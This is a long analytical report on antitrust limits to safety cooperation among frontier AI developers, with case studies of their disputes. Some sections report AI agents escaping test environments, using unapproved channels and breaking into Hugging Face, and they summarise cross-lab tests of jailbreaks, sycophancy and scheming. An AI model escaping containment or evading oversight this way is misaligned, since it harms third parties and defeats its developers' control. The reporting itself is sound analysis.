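Good motives don't make an agreement to limit output legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. This precedent is awkward for AI companies, which argue for pacing largely on the grounds that competition makes them careless. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's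 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the decision as a reason agencies arguably can't weigh safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

The companies could defend an agreement to hold back a model until it passes a test by arguing that it improves the product, since customers want models that don't break into their networks. The rule of reason recognises product improvement as a justification, but no court has yet decided whether this argument works for frontier AI.

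Sharing a vulnerability carries much less antitrust risk. If A tells B about a jailbreak, B can repair its model, and both companies remain free to set their prices, release dates and research plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* classes threat indicators, model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to share. Discussions of capabilities, training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation are closer to what antitrust law forbids.

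The FMF's exchange covers information on both sides of this line, because its members may also share information about capabilities of concern. A cautious lawyer would allow a warning that a model can help design a virus, but would remove the model's launch date.

Developers can attract antitrust attention even when they share information against a common opponent. In April 2026 an interviewer asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the joint work by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against model copying. Assefi declined to discuss it specifically but said that the division monitored the AI field, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He did not accuse the companies of anything, but his answer would probably not reassure their lawyers.

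### The class action over pacing

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. As Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of what subscribers pay for.

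The alleged agreement took place largely in public on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposals the same day. The plaintiffs argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

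Under antitrust law, companies can form an agreement by committing themselves to a common plan, even if they sign nothing, supply no consideration and leave the details unsettled. Anthropic could therefore be liable for an understanding with OpenAI that it could never have enforced as a contract.

The plaintiffs still have to prove the common plan. Four executives can each favour a slowdown without committing to one, and any company may slow down on its own. OpenAI paused some of its training after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight, and it didn't need a rival's consent to do so. The plaintiffs must also show that the alleged agreement harmed subscribers, which may be hard if the models kept improving. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted in November that Anthropic was still developing more advanced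 systems.

So far, the case has been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, 2026). A federal judge then refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 16 November 2026). That ruling didn't settle whether the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and the class was still only proposed.

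### Whether the companies need a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem, and in his September essay he asked the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

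The two positions conflict less than they seem, because companies can do a good deal of safety work without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Testing and warnings of that kind probably need no waiver, though joint limits on computing power or on the use of AI to build better AI probably would.

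Several current and former officials take roughly OpenAI's view. Jonathan Kanter, who formerly ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any frontier laboratory that had a concern, and said in mid-September that none had asked. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators by 7 October. They wanted a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, considerably more than Amodei had requested in public.

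Critics distrust the motive behind the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the same complaint and adds that new companies could hardly afford to comply with the regulations Amodei proposes.

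The objection is strongest where established companies would write rules that newcomers must follow. It is weaker against a pause that binds only the leading companies, since their competitors could use the time to catch up. A financial interest also doesn't prove that the safety concern is insincere. But a regulator can't verify Amodei's motives, and a waiver would protect a company whether or not its concern was sincere.

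The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber gives no count of the answers, so this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

Congress has a more modest option, a bill Senators Banks and Schiff proposed in July that would exempt the sharing of threat information (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). The bill would give companies more certainty about an activity that enforcers already tend to consider lawful, but it would do little for pacing.

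### The protection that already exists

The strongest existing protection from antitrust law comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, exchanging cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation" of the antitrust laws (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Felstead sees some merit in applying this to AI safety research but recommends an explicit exemption. Because the act is about attacks on computer systems, it fits a jailbreak that helps someone break into a network better than one that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

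The act also has an expiry date. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and it has depended on temporary extensions since then. In March 2026 Felstead still described the exemption as in place, but a company would have to confirm that the act was in force on the day it sent a warning.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, including testing and the exchange of results. It requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, rather than the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs normally receive. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a coordinated pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent procedure with a time limit.

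Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). That letter had been in place for 39 years, but its withdrawal shows that the department can revoke such assurances.

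There is little general guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and Woodward has said that the administration may update that statement. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal, which suggests that he objects more to exemptions than to cooperation. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had issued none by July, according to aicentral.

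| Protection | Sharing a vulnerability | Pausing together | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 cybersecurity act, while in force | Covered if it counts as a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure | Not covered | Bars antitrust claims over covered sharing |
| Joint research act | Probably covered as part of joint research | Excluded as a limit on output | Can limit damages; lawsuits remain possible |
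| 2014 policy statement | Covered if it concerns cyber threats | Not covered | Courts may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter | Available on request | Companies could ask; approval uncertain | Does not prevent them |

The last column matters because the September lawsuit came from subscribers. Even a friendly Justice Department can't promise that customers or state attorneys general won't sue.

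### Who can enforce a promise when rivals do not

A regulator can sometimes act on a safety promise that no rival could enforce. The FTC may pursue a company for deception if its statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. The agency doesn't have to prove a contract. A specific claim, such as that the company constantly supervises every test, is easier to disprove than a general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

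On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official told ABC News that the investigation covered allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. In October the agency sent civil subpoenas to both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, since they would let investigators compare what the companies promised with what they did. When the investigation became public, Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

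California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

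Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet tested the allegations. If the suit succeeds, OpenAI will have to pay for breaking assurances even though it had no contract with a rival that contained them.

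Four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI under the same unfair competition law in November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. That is far more than any of the companies promised, so the case is little evidence of whether courts would enforce the promises they did make.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. These laws remove much of the freedom that made company policies so weak, because a developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. But it can still rewrite the framework, and the prospect of a fine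 gives it a reason to promise less.

The state laws have so far survived a federal attempt to override them. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that a draft federal bill released in June would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that by early December, none of the three main proposals in Congress would override stronger state laws, and none had passed.

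A rival can't bring these government cases itself, but it can send evidence to a regulator, which costs less than a lawsuit. It can also sue a competitor for false advertising if it can show that it lost business as a result. Such a suit covers only statements made to win customers, so it wouldn't cover a broken promise to share a jailbreak privately.

### Whether the strongest agreements are the riskiest

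Antitrust law may permit safety agreements only when they have little effect. Sharing warnings about jailbreaks carries little legal risk because it doesn't affect competition. A joint cap on computing power could change which company leads the industry, so the risk is high.

The argument is right about joint slowdowns, and the companies can't avoid the risk by leaving the agreement unwritten. The September lawsuit involves no signed document. A private understanding between two chief executives would be just as illegal as a contract, and harder for either of them to enforce. A written agreement gives a plaintiff evidence, but it can also show that the companies kept prices and release dates out of their talks.

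An agreement's effect on competition does not measure its value for safety. A timely warning about a serious flaw could prevent a disaster without changing anyone's market share. An outside evaluator with an employee's access to a company's systems might catch a dangerous model early, and Holland & Knight points out that hiring one requires no coordination with competitors. A common standard can make every model safer, but aicentral warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold also gains influence over when a competitor's model may be released.

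The government could also impose a slowdown itself. If Congress ordered each developer to stop training at a certain threshold, the companies would need no agreement with each other. Disputes over who had stopped in time would then go to a regulator instead of depending on a contract or on the companies' trust in each other.

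## How actual disputes between AI developers were settled

There is no public record of a frontier developer taking another to court or arbitration over a safety-sharing agreement. The closest evidence comes from five episodes since 2024. Four were disputes between developers over customer terms, a company's founding purpose, departing employees and a military contract. In the fifth, OpenAI had safety news that its rivals needed. The subscribers' lawsuit over pacing is a different kind of case because all the developers are defendants.

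### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, news broke that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API, which lets outside programmers connect their software to Anthropic's models. Crouse reported in *Claude API Controversy* (2025) that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to test the unreleased GPT-5.

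The dispute concerned a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product. The Decoder, citing a WIRED investigation, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with OpenAI's models on coding, creative writing and answers to sensitive requests, such as those involving self-harm or defamation.

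Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude and, in a statement to WIRED, accused it of "a direct violation of our terms of service", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI called its use of Claude "industry standard" and said it respected the decision but found it disappointing, The American Bazaar reported. It also pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic abruptly revokes OpenAI’s access to Claude API*.

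Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about where to draw the line between benchmarking and product development. An OpenAI engineer who found that Claude wrote better code than GPT-5 would have measured a competitor's product and also learned what to improve before GPT-5 launched. No neutral party examined whether OpenAI had been benchmarking or developing a product. Anthropic interpreted its own terms, decided that OpenAI had broken them and closed OpenAI's account.

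A company that sells an online service can punish a breach by cutting off the customer, without proving damages to a judge. This makes it harder to tell how much Anthropic's clause on competing products mattered, since Anthropic might have stopped serving a competitor without it. The clause did at least give Anthropic a reason it could state publicly, and OpenAI did not publicly contest Anthropic's right to act.

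However, Anthropic said that OpenAI would keep its access for benchmarking and safety evaluations because such access was standard practice in the industry. The clause Anthropic cited did not require this exception. Both companies therefore appealed to custom as well as to the contract, OpenAI to excuse what it had done and Anthropic to limit the punishment.

### The mutual evaluation

In June and early July 2025, under an agreement between them, each of the two companies ran its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models through the other's API. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests, so each gave its competitor more freedom with its models than an ordinary customer has.

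Anthropic ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and on its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that a version of Claude did much of the testing, inventing difficult situations from 250 starting prompts and holding long conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, with the tested model's identity hidden in nearly all cases. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and its tools did not work with OpenAI's flagship o3-pro.

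Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any model from either company. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better overall, although o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often agreed to help simulated users plan an attack or make drugs after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and in the worst cases the models encouraged people who appeared to be delusional.

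OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas:

- Claude was strong at following the operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, and slightly outperformed o3 in some of these tests.
- It resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- In tests for invented facts, it declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. This kept it from making many false statements but also made it less useful.
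- In tests for scheming, which look for deceptive behaviour in pursuit of a goal, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates.

Each company designed the tests it ran on the other's models, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, OpenAI reused some prompts that human testers had developed against its own models, and these might miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons. But each also published results favorable to the other, which is some evidence that they tested in good faith.

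OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. This gave each company a chance to object to the other's findings, though neither described a procedure for settling objections or a penalty for publishing an unfair result. OpenAI would presumably have found it harder to publish a misleading attack on Claude while Anthropic held many transcripts about GPT-4o. The risk of retaliation may have kept both companies fair more effectively than a fairness clause would have.

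The companies finished testing before the access dispute became public, and they still published their reports almost four weeks after it did, on 27 August. The dispute might have stopped the project if Anthropic had cut off all of OpenAI's access in June, because OpenAI ran its tests through the same API.

OpenAI described the exercise as the first major one of its kind and hoped that labs would keep holding each other accountable. The companies do not appear to have published a second round. In September 2026 they were reportedly still negotiating a contract for testing each other's models, which suggests that the 2025 arrangement had not become routine. The exercise shows that two rivals could cooperate once on sensitive work without an elaborate public agreement, but it does not show that they could sustain that cooperation.

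### Musk and the "founding agreement"

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and invested $38 million in its early years. He later left after a struggle for control and started a competitor, xAI. Metz and Rocha recount in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that Musk sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of breaking the organisation's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of the public good. No single signed contract set out this agreement, so Musk pieced it together from messages and founding papers.

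Musk had changed his claims by the trial in spring 2026. He now argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning it had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched itself. Neither claim requires a contract with definite terms, which would have been hard to find in a collection of emails. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, according to The Decoder (2026). Altman also accused Musk of trying to hinder OpenAI to benefit xAI.

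During the three-week trial, the parties presented hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI Avoided a Costly Court Loss to Elon Musk*, 2026). On 18 May, after no more than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the questions about the time limit and never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

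The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the claims on the spot (Fortune, 2026).

Musk vowed to appeal. On 19 May, his lawyers asked the court for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. According to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, the court had not yet granted one, and Musk had not filed a formal notice of appeal.

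The remaining claims concern competition more than OpenAI's mission. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft kept investors from backing rivals and made exclusive arrangements for technology and computing power. In June the judge doubted that these claims were viable, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has counterclaimed for unfair competition and interference with its business. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute (NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*).

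The verdict shows that it can be hard to tell when an informal promise between AI developers has been broken. Musk was complaining about a gradual change in OpenAI's purpose and structure, so the parties had to argue about when he should have noticed it. If an agreement instead requires a company to deliver a warning by Friday, and none has arrived by Saturday, the breach is obvious. The verdict does not establish that informal promises are worthless, because no one ruled on the promise.

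The trial still embarrassed OpenAI. Witnesses called Altman dishonest, and some of his private messages became internet jokes. A company deciding whether to ignore an informal promise might reasonably fear such a trial even if it expected to win. However, the embarrassment came from the litigation as a whole, and Musk would probably have caused some of it whatever OpenAI had promised in 2015.

### xAI and the employees who left for OpenAI

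xAI also accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. OpenAI had made no relevant promise to xAI. Trade-secret law protects confidential business information even between companies that have no contract with each other, and xAI relied on that.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade-secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, and Lin found that their departures did not amount to misconduct by OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She also noted that xAI had not alleged any facts showing that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI (Brittain, *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026)).

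xAI revised its complaint and lost again on 15 June. This time Lin did not allow another amendment. She held that asking new employees to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had failed to allege plausibly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

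The case ended before the court had to consider how xAI could prove that OpenAI used a stolen secret. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expects this to be one of the hardest questions in such lawsuits. A rival usually can't tell from a finished model which training methods its developer used, and the developer can say it discovered the same method independently.

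A company that shares safety information under a signed agreement would be in a better position than xAI. It could prove that its rival received the information, and if the agreement limited how the rival could use it, the company wouldn't need to show that the rival induced anyone to steal it. Misuse would still be hard to prove, so the agreement would be more useful if it also let someone inspect the rival's records.

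### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Anthropic's concerns included autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. At the end of February, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Because Anthropic had not agreed to a similar deal, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

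Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote an angry memo to employees, which leaked. As Goldman reported in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026), Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and described many of Altman's statements as lies. Altman had recently publicly called an Anthropic advertising campaign dishonest. At a summit in India, the two men had refused to hold hands for a group photograph.

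OpenAI did the most damage by accepting the contract while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing similar terms. This weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, whatever OpenAI intended. Altman did offer some help, saying when the deal was announced that OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. This may have been of limited help to Anthropic, since it could also make the company look unreasonable if it still refused.

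Anthropic could not accuse OpenAI of breaking an agreement, because the companies had never publicly promised each other to insist on particular limits. Both had signed voluntary safety commitments, but Amodei's complaint was about honesty and motives. The Pentagon chose which company to do business with, but no one ruled on whether OpenAI had treated Anthropic fairly.

If the developers had agreed beforehand to refuse certain terms, the customer could have argued that they were conspiring to restrain trade in violation of antitrust law.

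Some cooperation continued despite the quarrel. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling attention to the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had joined forces on the Pacing the Frontier letter. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI risks for several weeks.

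Goldman had asked in March how much safety cooperation the public could expect from two leaders who so obviously disliked each other. The public can apparently expect quite a lot, at least when the leaders' interests coincide. Both companies sell access to closed models and stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. That gave them good commercial reasons to take the same side even if they didn't trust each other, so their return to cooperation is weak evidence of trust.

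### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident is relevant here because other developers were running similar tests and needed to know what had happened, although it did not begin as a dispute between frontier developers, since Hugging Face is not one.

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's accompanying technical report:

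| Date in 2026 | What happened | Whom this informed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a software flaw that its agents had exploited | JFrog, the software's developer |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI yet |
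| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement and contacted Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public, including other developers |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full findings | The public, including other developers |

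OpenAI (2026) also said in its first announcement and later updates that it was notifying the owners of other affected services. None of these accounts mentions a private warning to Anthropic, Google or another rival, or any use of the FMF's channel. As far as the public record shows, other developers learned of OpenAI's role from the announcement on 21 July, about a day after OpenAI made the connection and more than a week after the breach.

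Anthropic's reaction fits this account. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the public revelations prompted Anthropic to check its own models. A private warning from OpenAI the day before would have made little difference to the timing, but one in late May could have mattered much more, because Anthropic had not yet discovered its own earliest break-in, from April.

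OpenAI would have had trouble sending that warning. The team that noticed the strange behaviour in May did not make its significance clear to the leaders who handled the security response in July. Those leaders repaired the damage and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. Even a contract requiring a warning within 72 hours would probably have led to an argument about when the 72 hours began, with OpenAI saying it could not report a danger it had not yet recognised.

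The incident arguably fell within the scope of the FMF agreement, which includes a model's ability to operate autonomously. But the agreement only enables members to share information, so it appears to have left OpenAI to decide whether to do so. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* describes how members had used the same channel that spring to report companies copying their models. Those members were reporting misconduct by outsiders, whereas OpenAI would have been reporting its own.

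There was a good argument for going public instead. A notice through the FMF would not have reached SpaceXAI and every other developer outside the organisation, or potential victims of similar attacks. OpenAI had also publicly announced another incident a day earlier, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted on the programming site GitHub (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). A private channel could still have carried details too dangerous to publish before the flaws were fixed.

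By 24 July, AI executives were publicly demanding more details about the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, posted 13 points to investigate, and the security company Penligent listed eight aspects of the attack that OpenAI had not disclosed. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that Redwood and METR, another independent research organisation, would assess the models' behaviour. The demands may have hastened this, though OpenAI could have been planning it already.

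No federal rule required OpenAI to report its internal models or the incident, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by the research institute IAPS. IAPS recommends expanding secure channels between companies and the government. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) likewise argues that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal authorities. The FBI declined to comment, and Hugging Face said it had itself reported the attack to law enforcement.

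Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation of the attack, even though his company had good reason to be angry. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's review and gave it access to models for improving its defences. Neither company publicly cited a contract. They already did business together, and Hugging Face stood to gain from staying on good terms. Delangue also argued that no single company could solve AI safety while working in secret.

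OpenAI's competitors showed similar restraint, at least among their leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development, but warned against treating it as one company's failure and wanted every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic had by then disclosed break-ins by its own models, so attacking OpenAI would have been awkward. Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators continuous access to each developer and making them responsible for reporting incidents. That would at least make warnings depend less on the company with the most to lose from them.

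### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

Informal cooperation depends on what employees feel free to say to people outside the company. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

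The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

OpenAI had brought METR in to study the Hugging Face incident. On OpenAI's account, an employee can overstep the company's limits even with an evaluator it has invited in, while on Korbak's, those limits were unclear to someone whose work required such contact. Either way, an OpenAI engineer who wants to call a friend at Anthropic about a jailbreak now has more reason to ask a lawyer first.

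### Disputes that leave no trace

The public cases are a poor sample of all disputes between developers. A company that receives a late warning will probably complain by telephone, and if the other company apologises, nobody outside hears about it. Companies are more likely to sue or leak memos when their relationship has already broken down. Musk or his company brought both of the lawsuits described here, and other rivals might have settled the same disagreements quietly.

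Even litigation can end without revealing what the parties agreed to. SpaceXAI sued over Apple's integration of ChatGPT into its devices, then settled with Apple confidentially. A Texas federal court refused to let OpenAI see the terms because they weren't relevant to the remaining case against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). If mediation ends the dispute between Musk and OpenAI, the public may not learn why, because the mediator has to tell the judge only whether the mediation took place and whether it resolved the case.

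The Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are also confidential, so its members may have invoked their agreement many times or never. The lack of a public case doesn't show whether they all obey the agreement or all ignore it, because neither would lead to a lawsuit.

In the table below, an entry of "no" therefore means that there is no public sign of an effect.

| Dispute | What the complaining side appealed to | Did it change the outcome? | Did a breach have a cost? | What governed |
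|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI over access to Claude | Anthropic's commercial terms | Probably; Anthropic cited them when it ended general access | Yes, OpenAI lost that access | The agreement, enforced by Anthropic itself; custom may explain the exception for safety tests |
| Musk and OpenAI over its mission | A "founding agreement", then a charitable trust | No; Musk sued too late | No damages; the trial embarrassed OpenAI | Neither; the time limit decided the first phase |
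| xAI and OpenAI over departing employees | Trade-secret law | No; the court dismissed the case | No breach established | Neither; xAI failed to allege misconduct by OpenAI |
| Anthropic and OpenAI over the Pentagon contract | Honesty and safety principles, not an agreement between them | No | Public criticism | Neither; the Pentagon chose its supplier |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face over the breach | No contract, as far as is public | Their existing dealings may have helped them cooperate | No contractual penalty known | Possibly the relationship |
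| Warning other developers about the breach | Nothing, as far as is public; the FMF agreement existed but only permits sharing | No | No | Neither; OpenAI chose when to announce it |

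## What happened to promises and cooperation as competition grew

A company can avoid breaking a promise by revising it first. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading developers revised their safety policies several times, and some of the newer versions let a company do less if its rivals do less. The companies began to cooperate more openly over the same period, so competition did not affect every kind of commitment in the same way.

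### Safety rules that depend on a rival

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards those abilities require. Under the version of 15 April 2025, a model that OpenAI rates as High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds an exception, under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

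OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. OpenAI didn't explain its reasoning at length, but the third condition suggests that if anyone can already use one model to help make a weapon, a second such model adds less danger than the first did.

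Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared. Its main weakness is that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, after advice from an internal safety group. A rival accused of having poor safeguards has no chance to reply before OpenAI lowers its own. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, so the rival can at least object afterwards.

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

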